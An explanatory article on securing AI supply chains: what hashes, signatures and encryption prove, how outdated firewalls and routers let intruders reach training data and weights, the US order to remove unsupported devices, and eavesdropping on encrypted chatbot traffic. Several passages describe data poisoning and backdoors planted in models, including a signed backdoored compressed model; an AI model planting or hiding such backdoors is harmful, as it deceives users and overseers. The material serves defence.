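# Supply-chain security for AI systems: outdated network devices, unverified datasets, encryption and digital signatures

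## The parts of an AI supply chain, and what hashes, signatures and encryption do

An AI supply chain is everything from outside suppliers that goes into an AI system or that the system needs to run. Few developers make every part of a system themselves. A company building a program to catch fraudulent email might download a labelled dataset from one site and a ready-made model from another, combine them using free software libraries, and rent computers for training. Most of this arrives over a network from people the company has never met.

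The company wants to know that each file is the one its supplier sent, and that it was trustworthy to begin with. Cryptography, the mathematics of protecting information with keys, is very good at showing that a file arrived unchanged, but it can do almost nothing to show that the file was trustworthy when the supplier sent it.

NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, a joint guide from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) and seven other national agencies, divides the AI supply chain into six kinds of component: training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. According to the guide, attackers already use data poisoning, which means placing material in training data to change how the resulting model behaves. The main additions in the current edition, dated March 2026, concern risk management, quarantining outside data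 before use, and testing how models perform, according to ASD's ACSC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), a list of changes from the group's Australian agency.

### One dataset, from author to deployed model

Suppose a university group creates training data by collecting 100,000 emails and labeling each one 1 for fraudulent or 0 for harmless. The group uploads the data to a third-party hosting site such as Hugging Face or Kaggle. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating machine-learning files, lists both sites among the hubs that store and distribute datasets and models.

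The company downloads the dataset, which passes through routers, firewalls and other network equipment, only some of it the company's own, to a storage server. The network equipment and the server are infrastructure. The training cluster reads the file into graphics processors or other accelerator chips, which are hardware and come with their own drivers and firmware. Training frameworks and dozens of smaller libraries, which are software, carry out the training. The company probably starts from a model that another organisation has already trained and adjusts it on the emails. It then deploys the new model, perhaps on a cloud provider's machines, which are a third-party service.

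Attackers can exploit each component in a different way. Poisoned data can be very hard to spot in a large dataset. A model can contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A malicious library can have a name one letter different from that of the library the developer meant to install. NCSC-NZ and its partners warn that a customer and an outside provider may each assume the other is looking after security. Checks tend to cover only some of these components. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) criticises current methods for examining the model file but not the libraries, drivers and other dependencies around it.

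A problem in one component also spreads to others. The US National Security Agency and five partner agencies point out in *AI Data Security* (2025) that bad training data compromises the models trained on it and any further models built on those.

### Four properties worth protecting

Confidentiality means that people without permission cannot read the data. NIST, the US standards institute, defines integrity in its guideline on cryptographic mechanisms as meaning that nobody has modified or deleted data "in an unauthorized and undetected manner". Cryptography makes it very likely that such changes will be detected, but it cannot stop a person with access to a disk from overwriting a file.

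Authenticity, which NIST calls source authentication, means that the data come from the party named as their source. Availability means that authorised people can use the data and the system when they need them. NIST does not list availability among the services that cryptography can provide, since a hash, for example, cannot keep a server running. Encryption can even reduce availability, because an organisation that loses its only key can no longer read its encrypted data.

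A dataset can have all four properties and still be poisoned. If the university group deliberately labelled 500 fraudulent emails as harmless, the file could still be confidential, intact, authentic and available, and the company would train on the false labels.

### Hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. In notation,

h = H(D)

where D is the dataset, H is the hash function and h is the fingerprint. D can be of nearly any size, while h always has the same length. With SHA-256, one of the functions in NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2015), h is 256 bits long, which people usually write as 64 hexadecimal characters.

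A good hash function is one-way, meaning nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given fingerprint. It is also collision-resistant, meaning nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. Without collision resistance, a dishonest publisher could prepare a clean dataset and a poisoned one with the same fingerprint, show reviewers the clean one and ship the poisoned one. NIST no longer allows SHA-1, an older hash function, for making new signatures because of attacks on it.

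To check a file, the consumer hashes the copy that arrived and compares the result with the fingerprint of the original. A match shows that the file has not changed, provided the fingerprint is genuine. An attacker who can replace a dataset on a web page can usually replace the fingerprint beside it too, so the two will still match. A hash alone is therefore good at detecting a corrupted download, but it detects deliberate tampering only if the fingerprint came through a channel the attacker does not control. For this reason, NIST recommends against relying on a hash alone unless the risk of deliberate alteration is very low.

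One fix is to use a message authentication code, or MAC, which is a checksum t = MAC(k, D) that only someone who knows the secret key k can compute. This works well between two parties, because if I hold the key and did not make the checksum, you did. With more key holders, a valid checksum no longer shows who made it. If ten thousand people download a public dataset, each of them would need k to check it, so each of them could also forge the checksum.

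### Signatures and certificates

A digital signature avoids this problem by using two keys. The signer generates a private key, sk, and a mathematically related public key, pk. She keeps sk secret but can give pk to anyone, because nobody can efficiently work out sk from pk. Signing and checking work as follows.

1. The publisher computes h = H(D).
2. She computes s = Sign(sk, h) and publishes s together with D.
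3. The consumer receives a file D′, which may or may not equal D, and computes h′ = H(D′) with the same hash function.
4. He runs Verify(pk, h′, s), which returns "valid" or "invalid".

A valid result shows that the holder of sk approved exactly these bytes. Anyone can run the check, and only the holder of sk could have made the signature, so it is evidence against a publisher who later denies having approved a dataset. NIST calls this support for non-repudiation and adds that the final judgement is a legal one.

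Suppose a dataset consists of one label, the single character 1 with no line break, meaning that an email is fraudulent. Its SHA-256 fingerprint begins 6b86b273. If somebody changes that one byte to 0, meaning harmless, the fingerprint begins 5feceb66. NIST notes that any change to a hash function's input will very probably produce a different output.

Now sign it, using a toy version of RSA, one of the approved signature methods. To keep the arithmetic short, let h be only the first two hexadecimal characters of the fingerprint. For the original file that is 6b, or 107 in ordinary decimal numbers. The publisher's public key is the pair (n, e) = (143, 7) and her private key is (n, d) = (143, 43). She signs by raising h to the power d and keeping the remainder after division by n:

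s = 107⁴³ mod 143 = 94

The consumer raises the signature to the power e:

94⁷ mod 143 = 107

If the untouched file arrived, his hash is also 107 and the signature is valid. If the altered file arrived, his hash is 5f, or 95, which doesn't match 107, so verification fails. The attacker would need a signature that turns into 95, and computing one requires d. Anyone can find d in this toy example, because 143 is easily factored into 11 × 13. In real RSA keys, n is hundreds of digits long, and nobody knows how to factor it in a useful time. Real signatures also use the whole fingerprint, with some extra formatting. The same check works on a dataset of several terabytes. Changing a single byte makes verification fail, but the check doesn't show which byte changed.

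So far the consumer has assumed that pk belongs to the publisher. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) explains why this assumption is unsafe. Anyone can generate a valid key pair, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States, and the signature would still verify.

A certificate closes this gap with a signed statement that binds a public key to a name, such as a web domain or a person. A certification authority, an organisation that checks identities, signs the statement with its own private key. The consumer checks the authority's signature, takes the publisher's pk from the certificate, and uses it to check the dataset. He must still get the authority's own public key from a source he already trusts, often his operating system, but he now needs to trust a few authorities rather than guess about every publisher. If a private key leaks, the authority can list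 its certificate as revoked, but this helps only consumers who check the list. A certificate also doesn't show that the person named in it is competent or honest.

NIST does not expect the methods in the 2023 standard to withstand a large quantum computer. It has since specified replacements, including SLH-DSA, which is based on hash functions. NSA and its partners advise developers to use quantum-resistant signatures for training data.

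### Encryption

Encryption turns readable data into ciphertext that is useless without a key. In the symmetric kind, the same secret key k locks and unlocks:

c = Enc(k, D) and D = Dec(k, c)

The usual algorithm is AES, which is fast enough for whole datasets. Its drawback is the number of keys. NIST calculates that 1,000 parties who all want to communicate privately in pairs need 499,500 different keys, and each pair has to share its key secretly beforehand.

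Public-key encryption needs only one key pair per party, or 1,000 in all. The keys' roles are the reverse of those in signing, so anyone can encrypt with pk, and only the holder of sk can decrypt. Public-key encryption is much slower than symmetric encryption, so in practice people encrypt the dataset with a fresh symmetric key and use public-key methods to establish that key between the two sides. TLS, the protocol behind https addresses, combines certificates, signatures and encryption in this way to protect a connection between two computers.

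An attacker who cannot read an encrypted file may still be able to change it usefully. AES works on small blocks, and NIST warns that if a system encrypts each block separately, an adversary can swap blocks, possibly without anyone noticing. Authenticated-encryption modes fix this by adding an integrity check under the same key, but that guarantee holds only between people who have the key. Secrecy serves no purpose for a public dataset, which anyone may download, and encryption does not detect whether a file was poisoned before it was encrypted.

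| Tool | Confidentiality | Integrity | Authenticity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash alone | No | Against accidents; against attackers only if h comes by a trusted route | No | No |
| MAC | No | Yes, for holders of the key | Only when exactly two parties hold the key | No |
| Signature | No | Yes, from the moment of signing | Yes, if the consumer knows whose key it is | No |
| Certificate | No | For the public key inside it | Ties that key to a name | No |
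| Encryption | Yes | Only in authenticated modes | Only in authenticated modes, between two key holders | No |

### Four positions an attacker may hold

How much hashes, signatures and encryption help depends on where an attacker interferes. Let D₀ be the material as its original source produced it, D₁ the dataset the publisher signs, D₂ the file the consumer receives, and D₃ the data the training job reads. An attacker can interfere at four points.

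*At the original source*, the attacker influences what goes into D₀. He might write some of the emails that the university group collects, edit a web page that a dataset builder later copies, or work as a labeller and deliberately mislabel data. The publisher may be honest and never notice.

An attacker *at the publisher* controls what becomes D₁. He may have broken into the publisher's computers or stolen the signing key, or he may be the publisher.

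An attacker *on the path* sits between publisher and consumer and changes D₁ into a different D₂, for example by controlling a router or another device or link that the traffic crosses. For the purposes of the signature, a hosting site that only stores a file its author has already signed is also on the path. If the site signs the file itself, it counts as the publisher.

*Inside the consumer's own systems*, the attacker changes D₂ into D₃ after the download. He may be an employee with access to the storage server or an intruder who got in through another weakness.

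The publisher computed s from H(D₁), and the consumer runs Verify(pk, H(D₂), s). If the result is "valid", and nobody has stolen the key or broken the hash function, then D₂ = D₁. An attacker on the path therefore cannot change the data unnoticed, but he can still damage every download so that every check fails, which turns an attack on integrity into one on availability. Verification does not involve D₀, so it cannot detect changes made before signing. Any data poisoned by then is already part of D₁, and the signature covers it too. NCSC-NZ and its partners likewise caution that checksums, hashes and signatures check a file against its source and cannot reveal changes made before publication.

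Signing earlier helps somewhat. NSA and its partners want the original version of a dataset signed, and every later revision signed by the person who made it. If the university group signs the raw emails before anyone cleans or relabels them, a consumer who has that signature and the raw files can detect tampering in the later steps. The signature still doesn't reveal whether an email was malicious when it arrived.

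The signature doesn't protect against an attacker at the publisher, and may do harm by making the attacker's file look trustworthy. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, describe a case later in the chain, where many people run models that a third party has compressed to use less memory. That third party could insert a backdoor and sign the result, and the signature would be as valid as an honest one because it proves only who held the key.

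Even during delivery, a signature protects a model only if someone checks it. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but whoever deploys them still has to enforce signature checks at download manually.

A check at download establishes that D₂ = D₁, but it can't detect changes made during the weeks the file then spends on the consumer's server. NSA and its partners therefore advise keeping training data in a signed database, checking it again when a training run opens it, and aborting the run if the check fails. This detects tampering by an intruder who can write to the storage server, but not by one who can also alter the checking program or replace the public key it uses with their own.

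## How outdated routers and firewalls let attackers in

Intruders who want to change files on a company's storage server often get in through an edge device, a machine at the boundary of a network that people outside can reach. Edge devices include routers, firewalls, load balancers and the VPN gateways that let staff connect to the office network from elsewhere. Many stay in service long after their manufacturers have stopped issuing fixes for them.

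### End of support

A device reaches end of support when its manufacturer no longer monitors its software for defects or issues patches, according to *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A firewall still filters traffic after support ends, so its owner may see no reason to pay for a new one.

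Once a manufacturer stops patching a device, the danger grows, partly because the manufacturer keeps fixing its newer products. In November 2026 the firewall maker SonicWall told customers to replace its sixth-generation models immediately, since it would no longer patch them however severe the flaw. Help Net Security's *SonicWall urges customers to replace Gen 6 firewalls now* (2026) explains the company's reasoning that when a flaw affects several generations, SonicWall repairs the newer ones and publishes an advisory, which attackers can use to find the flaw in the old ones. SonicWall profits if customers buy replacements, but its argument is sound because any manufacturer that publishes a fix also reveals something about the flaw.

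Support can also end for one part inside a device. In October 2026 the researcher Quentin Kaiser demonstrated a flaw in the chipmaker Broadcom's old Wi-Fi software, which router manufacturers had built into millions of products. According to Cybernews' *Secret Broadcom chip flaw lets nearby hackers take over millions of routers*, Kaiser says Broadcom had known of the flaw since 2018 but declined to give it a CVE identifier, the standard public reference number, because the software was obsolete. In Global Security Mag's *16-year-old Broadcom Wi-Fi flaw exposes millions of routers*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs explains that without an identifier, scanning companies have nothing to base a detection rule on, and CISA cannot add the flaw to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. An owner could scan every router regularly and never learn of the problem. The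 attacker must be within Wi-Fi range, so this flaw suits an attack on one chosen target better than a mass campaign.

### Why attackers choose edge devices

A firewall has to face the internet, unlike the office laptops that normally sit behind it, and it also has unusual privileges inside the network. Edge devices such as firewalls have "extensive reach into an organization's network" and connect to the systems that manage user accounts, according to the background section of a CISA directive on unsupported devices, reprinted in Intelligence Community News' *CISA releases directive on edge device risk mitigation*.

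Network devices are also hard to monitor, because many cannot run the monitoring software that companies usually install on laptops and servers. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises a year of cases at Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins, describes espionage groups that choose routers and VPN gateways for this reason. Some install BRICKSTORM, a malicious program that stays in the device's memory and often survives reboots and clean-up. The devices have so little storage that investigators may find few traces of it.

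In some BRICKSTORM cases the attackers stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so one that discovers an intruder on day 400 has already lost the records of the first 310 days, including those of the break-in. It may never learn which device the attacker came in through or what they copied in the first months.

Installing a patch may not remove an attacker who is already inside the device. CISA issued Emergency Directive 25-03 after attackers used previously unknown flaws in Cisco firewalls to gain access that lasted through reboots and system upgrades.

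### Unsupported, unpatched and misconfigured devices

People often describe any insecure router as "outdated", but this runs together problems that need different remedies.

Once a manufacturer stops supporting a device, the owner cannot fix new flaws and has to replace the device or take it off the network. CISA and its partners advise owners who cannot replace a device immediately to install the last available software version, which fixes only the flaws the manufacturer had patched by then.

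A device is *supported but unpatched* when the manufacturer has issued a fix that the owner has not installed. Fixing the flaw doesn't require new hardware. This may be the more common problem, at least among internet-connected devices in general. *Hackers seize on vulnerable IoT devices to spy, pivot and route traffic* (Geller, 2026) reports a study that found known flaws with available patches to be by far the biggest risk.

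A device with fully updated software can still let attackers in if it is *misconfigured*, meaning that its settings are insecure. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) reports that a Russian-speaking attacker took over more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, made by Fortinet, in more than 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. Amazon's investigators saw no sign that the attacker exploited a flaw in the firewalls. He searched the internet for devices whose administration page was open to anyone, then tried commonly reused passwords. The owners had not required a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

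The attacker, possibly a small group, had low to medium technical skill and used at least two commercial AI services to write tools and plan attacks. Amazon thinks the same campaign would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team. Attacks that required more than simple, automated steps mostly failed. A company that replaced an unsupported firewall with a new one would have been just as vulnerable if it left the administration page open and reused an old password.

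Attackers can also break into a supported, patched and well-configured device through a zero-day, a flaw they exploit before the manufacturer has released a fix. Replacing old equipment does not prevent this, but the owner of a supported device can expect a patch eventually.

### How common these attacks are

The broadest figures come from Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*, which combines incident data from many contributors. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Eclypsium, which sells device security, says the sample includes more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Verizon (2026) found that 31% of breaches began with an exploited flaw, the first time in the report's 19 years that exploited flaws had overtaken stolen credentials.

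That 31% covers flaws in every kind of software. In the 2025 edition, edge devices and VPNs made up 22% of the targets when attackers exploited flaws, up from 3% a year earlier, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. If the 22% share still held in 2026, attackers would have entered through them in about 7% of all breaches (0.22 × 0.31). This estimate is rough, since the two numbers come from different years, and Eclypsium reads the 2026 edition as showing further growth in attacks on network equipment.

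Organisations are slow to install patches and have become slower. According to Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report, they fully fixed about 54% of edge-device flaws over the year, taking a median of 32 days. In the 2026 edition, as reported by SecurityWeek (2026), organisations patched only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, down from 38%, and the median time for full patching rose from 32 to 43 days. A heavier workload may explain some of this decline, because the median organisation had 50% more of these flaws to fix.

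The figures in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) come from targeted attacks that the firm investigated during 2025. Kutscher says this work took more than 500,000 hours. Attackers got in through exploits in 32% of intrusions, very close to Verizon's share.

Mandiant also reports the average time attackers take to exploit a flaw, which was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher now estimates it at minus seven days, meaning that on average attackers began a week before the patch came out. This does not show that most flaws are exploited before a patch exists, because a few flaws exploited secretly for months could pull the mean well below zero.

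Suppose attackers start using a flaw seven days before the patch is released, and a company installs the patch 43 days after its release. The company is exposed for 50 days. Installing the patch on the day of its release would cut that to seven. An unsupported device with the same flaw would get no patch, so the company would be exposed until it replaced the device.

It is harder to say how many breaches happen because a device is past its end of support. Verizon's 22% must include supported devices, because organisations patched about half of the flaws. CISA says it knows of widespread campaigns against unsupported edge devices, but it has given few details. The Record's *CISA gives federal agencies one year to rip out end-of-life devices* reports that Nick Andersen, then the agency's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, said some of the attackers have ties to nation-states but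 declined to name the countries or the incidents. Outside CISA, there is good public evidence that attackers favour edge devices and a strong argument that unsupported ones are the easiest targets, but much less evidence about what share of breaches they account for.

Both datasets also include only breaches that somebody discovered. In Mandiant's data, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, but the median in espionage cases was 122 days. Since spies prefer devices that nobody monitors, the statistics probably miss some of the attacks that would matter most to a company with valuable secrets.

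### From the firewall to the training data and the model

Suppose an attacker has taken over the firewall of the company in the earlier example, which trains a model to catch fraudulent emails. Amazon's report documents how an intruder gets from the firewall to an administrator's account.

The firewall is a *foothold*, a machine the attacker controls and can use to get further into the network. He can also watch or redirect the traffic that passes through it, but he doesn't need to, because the firewall's configuration file is valuable enough. On the FortiGate devices, this file contained administrators' credentials, VPN passwords that the attacker could recover, and a map of the internal network.

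An attacker can use these stolen credentials to log in through the VPN as an employee. He can collect more with the device's built-in traffic-recording tools, since some passwords cross the network unencrypted. Kutscher notes that attackers can gather intelligence this way without accessing a workstation or server.

Once inside, the attacker moves through the network. In Amazon's cases, he targeted Active Directory, the Microsoft system in which many organisations keep their user accounts and permissions, and in the confirmed compromises he copied the complete credential database. In at least one case, the password of the most powerful account was in plain text. He may have found it in the firewall's configuration because somebody had reused it there, or it may have been weak.

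An attacker with an administrator's account can log in to the company's storage server just as its engineers do. The attacker could also try the training cluster's management network. Servers often contain a small separate controller, such as HP's iLO or Dell's iDRAC, that lets administrators operate the machine remotely. CISA calls these "out of band" interfaces because administrators reach them over a dedicated network connection. An intruder who controls one can restart the server or load different software on it, and security programs running on the server may not notice.

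An attacker who gets in through an outdated router or firewall can steal or alter what he finds. That may include the model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, which are stored in ordinary files. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 19 minutes. The thief then has the finished model without paying for the data or the training, unless the company encrypted the file and he lacks the key.

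Altering data is harder to notice. The attacker could relabel a few hundred fraudulent emails as harmless and wait for the next training run. A signature check before the run would catch this, unless he has used his administrator rights to disable it. The FortiGate attacker targeted backup servers, probably to prepare for ransomware. If an attacker also changed the backups, the company would have no clean copy to compare with the altered data.

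Neither Amazon's report nor Kutscher's overview names an AI developer among the victims. Amazon describes the FortiGate attacks as opportunistic. Mandiant saw high tech attacked more often than any other sector, at 17%, but that sector includes far more than AI. Real cases document the steps up to the administrator's account, but the last step, to datasets and weights, is an inference about what the same intruder could do at an AI company.

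I don't expect that step to be hard, but NCSC-NZ and its partners consider most risks to AI hardware similar to those facing conventional hardware.

 

That view fits this route well, because the firewall, the account database and the storage server in the example are products that a bank or a hospital might also use, and the same defences apply. The losses are less conventional. A single file can hold most of the value of an expensive training run, and a few hundred false labels among 100,000 are much harder to notice than a missing payment.

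### What separate networks interrupt

Network segmentation means dividing a network into zones and allowing only specified traffic between them. The email company might put its office computers in one zone and its training data in another, and let only the training cluster and two named engineers cross between them. An attacker who gets in through the VPN with a salesperson's password then cannot connect to the storage server. Segmentation interrupts the attack at the movement step, after the attacker has gained a foothold and stolen the first password.

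If the same firewall separates the office network from both the internet and the training data, an attacker who compromises it can rewrite the rules that protect the data. The boundary around the training data needs its own device, with different administrator credentials.

A separate management network keeps the controls of routers and firewalls off the public internet. In guidance for an earlier directive, CISA accepts a design where administrators can reach management interfaces only from a dedicated network, which they enter through a single guarded computer called a jump box. If the FortiGate owners had set up their firewalls this way, the attacker would have found no administration page on the internet to try passwords on.

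Segmentation can also limit how fast data leaves the network. If the storage zone could send data to the internet at no more than 10 megabits per second, copying the 140-gigabyte model would take about 31 hours instead of 19 minutes, which gives the company a much better chance of noticing.

There is some evidence that these measures work against less skilled attackers. The FortiGate attacker recorded in his notes that he failed because services were patched or the ports he needed were closed, and he usually moved on to easier victims. A patient espionage group is less likely to give up. Segmentation also has to leave routes open for the engineers and the cluster that need the data, and an attacker who steals an engineer's account can use that engineer's route. Amazon therefore recommends requiring a second proof of identity for all VPN and administrator access, and keeping backups that even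 an administrator cannot modify.

### The US order to remove unsupported devices

On 5 February 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-02, which orders US federal civilian agencies to find and remove their unsupported edge devices. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy sets out the requirements in detail. Only the first two requirements had come due by December 2026.

| Deadline | What agencies must do | December 2026 |
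|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Update unsupported software to a supported version where one exists, unless this would harm a critical function | In force |
| 5 May 2026 (3 months) | Give CISA an inventory of the devices they have that appear on its list of unsupported models | Past due date |
| 5 February 2027 (12 months) | Remove listed devices whose support has ended by that date | Not yet due |
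| 5 August 2027 (18 months) | Remove all other unsupported edge devices they have identified | Not yet due |
| 5 February 2028 (24 months) | Run a continuous process that finds devices before their support ends | Not yet due |

The directive also covers equipment and services that contractors run for an agency. It exempts operational technology, such as industrial control systems, and cloud services that agencies buy through FedRAMP, the government's programme for vetting them. The preamble, reprinted in *Binding Operational Directives BOD 26-02* (TripleHelix, 2026), also excludes national security systems and some military and intelligence systems. FedRAMP services still face some supervision. For example, when CISA issued a separate emergency directive in October 2025, FedRAMP (2025) told cloud providers to report the action they had taken.

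CISA tracks agencies' progress with the White House budget office, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* (2026). It does not fine agencies that miss a deadline. No compliance report appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how many agencies delivered their inventories in May. CISA's list of devices is not public either, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices* (2026). A private company that wants to follow the directive therefore has to look up each manufacturer's support dates itself.

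Security specialists disagree about the timetable. In comments published by SANS, a security training organisation, one called the schedule generous given the current threat, and another thought a year for replacement a little long. A third warned that the work may be very expensive and that agencies are likely to be unprepared. Both complaints seem fair. Attackers can exploit a flaw within days, so a year is a long time to leave one open, but an agency that doesn't know which devices it owns cannot replace them any faster.

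The directive covers only unsupported equipment. In June 2026 CISA issued another, BOD 26-04, on which security updates to install first. Inside Privacy reports that the agency linked BOD 26-04 to AI's effect on how many flaws people find and how fast attackers exploit them. Neither directive binds private AI developers, but CISA encourages other organisations to follow both.

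## What an encrypted connection protects when a network device is hostile

Suppose a laboratory downloads the 100,000 labelled emails from the earlier example through a router that an attacker controls, perhaps because its owner never changed the default password. The attacker can read, redirect, delay or alter every packet between the laboratory and the hosting site. If the download address begins with https, though, the laboratory's computer and the site use TLS, which engineers designed on the assumption that the network might be hostile.

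### How TLS shuts the router out

TLS begins with a handshake, a short exchange of messages before any data flows. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) divides the handshake into three stages.

The two computers start by agreeing on a version of TLS and a set of algorithms, and the site sends its certificate. The laboratory's computer checks that the certificate is in date, names the site the laboratory asked for, and carries a signature from an authority the computer already trusts. These checks are not enough by themselves, because certificates are public and the attacker can send a copy of the genuine one.

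Next comes key agreement, in which the two computers arrive at a shared secret although the router sees every message. A toy version uses two public numbers, 23 and 5. The laboratory's computer picks a secret number, 7, and sends 5⁷ mod 23 = 17. The site picks 3 and sends 5³ mod 23 = 10. Each side then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret:

10⁷ mod 23 = 14 and 17³ mod 23 = 14

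Both sides now hold 14, which never crossed the network. The attacker has seen 23, 5, 17 and 10, and to get 14 he must work out one of the secrets. That takes a few seconds here, but nobody knows how to do it in a useful time with numbers of realistic size.

The attacker could instead run two key agreements, posing as the site to the laboratory and as the laboratory to the site. To prevent this, the site signs the handshake messages with the private key that matches its certificate. The attacker has a copy of the certificate but not the private key, so he can't validly sign his own key-agreement numbers, and the laboratory's computer ends the connection.

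In the last stage, the computers derive symmetric keys from the shared secret and use them to protect the data with authenticated encryption. In TLS, the integrity check on each chunk also depends on the chunk's position in the sequence, so the download stops if the attacker changes a byte, drops a chunk or swaps two chunks.

An attacker can also record the encrypted traffic and hope that a future quantum computer will break the key agreement. This hardly matters for a public dataset, but it does matter for private training data or model weights that will still be valuable in ten years.

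### What the router can still see

The router needs each packet's destination address to forward it, so the attacker learns the hosting site's network address. He usually learns the site's name too, because the laboratory's computer looks it up and then normally sends it unencrypted at the start of the handshake. He can also count the bytes transferred, so if the laboratory downloads 2.31 gigabytes from a site whose public datasets have published sizes, he can probably guess which dataset it was.

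Size and timing reveal more when the laboratory's staff use a cloud chatbot through the same router. A language model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many services send each one as soon as it is ready. McDonald and Bar Or explain that modern encryption preserves length:

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a small constant. If an answer begins "Money laundering is", the tokens might be 5, 11 and 3 characters long, counting the spaces. The attacker subtracts C from each packet and has that sequence of lengths without decrypting anything. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Weiss and colleagues used such lengths to reconstruct 27% of chatbot responses and infer the topic of 53%.

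McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations on one topic without reconstructing any text. They chose the legality of money laundering as the topic, had a language model write 100 versions of the question, and sent each version 100 times to 28 commercial models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. For each encrypted answer, they recorded only the packet sizes and the time between packets, then trained classifiers on this data to separate the money-laundering conversations from the rest. They held back 20 of the 100 wordings for testing, so a classifier could not succeed by memorising questions.

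The paper's score combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, with recall, the share of on-topic conversations that the classifier flags. It reaches 100% only if the classifier can find every on-topic conversation without a false alarm. Scores were above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and the lowest was 71.2%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. For most models, packet sizes revealed much more than timing did.

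Very few real conversations concern any one topic, so McDonald and Bar Or also projected their results to a case with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. For 17 models, the projection gave 100% precision at 20% recall. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, precision fell from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall, which means eight or nine false alarms for each correct flag.

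A drop that steep suggests a small test. One false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated conversations would produce that 10.5%, so "100%" probably means no false alarms among 2,300, which is weak evidence about how many would occur among 10,000. If the true rate were one false alarm in 800 conversations, a test of 2,300 would still show none about one time in twenty, and the attacker would face 12 or 13 false alarms in every 10,000 conversations. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading of the projection. The study shows convincingly that encrypted traffic reveals topics, but not that anyone could use this to search a whole country's traffic for a rare one. An attacker on one laboratory's router has an easier job because he has far fewer conversations to sift through and can watch the same people for months.

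The study also tried three fixes on GPT-4o mini, a model on which they worked less well than on most.

| Fix | What the provider does | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | Adds text of random length to each chunk | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Batching | Sends five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Packet injection | Sends fake packets among the real ones, typically doubling or tripling the traffic | 98.1% | 93.3% |

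OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft deployed protections between August and October 2025. Some other providers declined, and several never answered. Microsoft's own summary, *Whisper Leak* (2025), describes the remaining risk on its Azure service, which now uses padding, as no longer practical.

The paper contains some support for this surprising description of a 92.9% score. In the main experiment, before any fix, the same Microsoft-hosted model scored 93.4%, but its projected precision at 10% recall was only 2.3%, or more than 40 false alarms per correct flag. So a score in the low nineties can be of little use to someone looking for a rare topic among a large number of people. This is less reassuring for a small organisation under individual surveillance.

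Later work has expanded what an eavesdropper might infer from encrypted traffic. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) identified which of ten models was answering with 97.7% accuracy, and which of six kinds of request the user had made with 76.7% accuracy, where guessing would give about 17%. When several AI agents worked together, they identified the type of task with up to 90.7% accuracy. The researchers tested open models they had downloaded, and each classifier chose only among options it had seen in training, so accuracy would probably be lower against unfamiliar commercial services.

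Microsoft suggests that worried users turn streaming off or use a VPN. With streaming off, the answer arrives whole, so the attacker can't see the sequence of token lengths. A VPN partly hides the pattern of individual connections from the router, but whoever runs the VPN can then observe the traffic instead.

### What the router can still change

The attacker can always block or delay traffic. If he blocks only the server that supplies security updates for the laboratory's training software, the laboratory keeps running the old version, and its engineers may mistake the failed downloads for an ordinary network fault.

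An attacker who controls the router can also redirect name lookups. Before connecting to a site, a computer asks the domain name system (DNS) for the site's network address. These queries often travel unencrypted, so the router can answer with the address of the attacker's server. Over https, the attack normally fails when the browser checks the server's certificate. In April 2018, attackers diverted traffic meant for Amazon's DNS servers and sent people trying to reach the cryptocurrency site MyEtherWallet to an impostor site. Cloudflare's *BGP leaks and crypto currencies* reports that https users saw a certificate signed by an unknown authority. Browsers warn about such certificates, and visitors are safe unless they click past the warning.

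Plain http uses no certificate and no integrity check. If the laboratory's download script contains an old http address, the attacker can swap the dataset for one in which 500 fraudulent emails are labeled harmless, and the laboratory cannot detect the swap from the connection.

A spying campaign has combined redirected lookups with plain http. *PlushDaemon compromises network devices for adversary-in-the-middle attacks*, published by the security firm ESET in November 2025, describes a China-aligned group that ESET calls PlushDaemon. The group breaks into a router or similar device and installs a program called EdgeStepper, which forwards every DNS query from the network behind the device to a server the group controls. If the query is for a software update site, that server replies with the address of one of the group's own machines.

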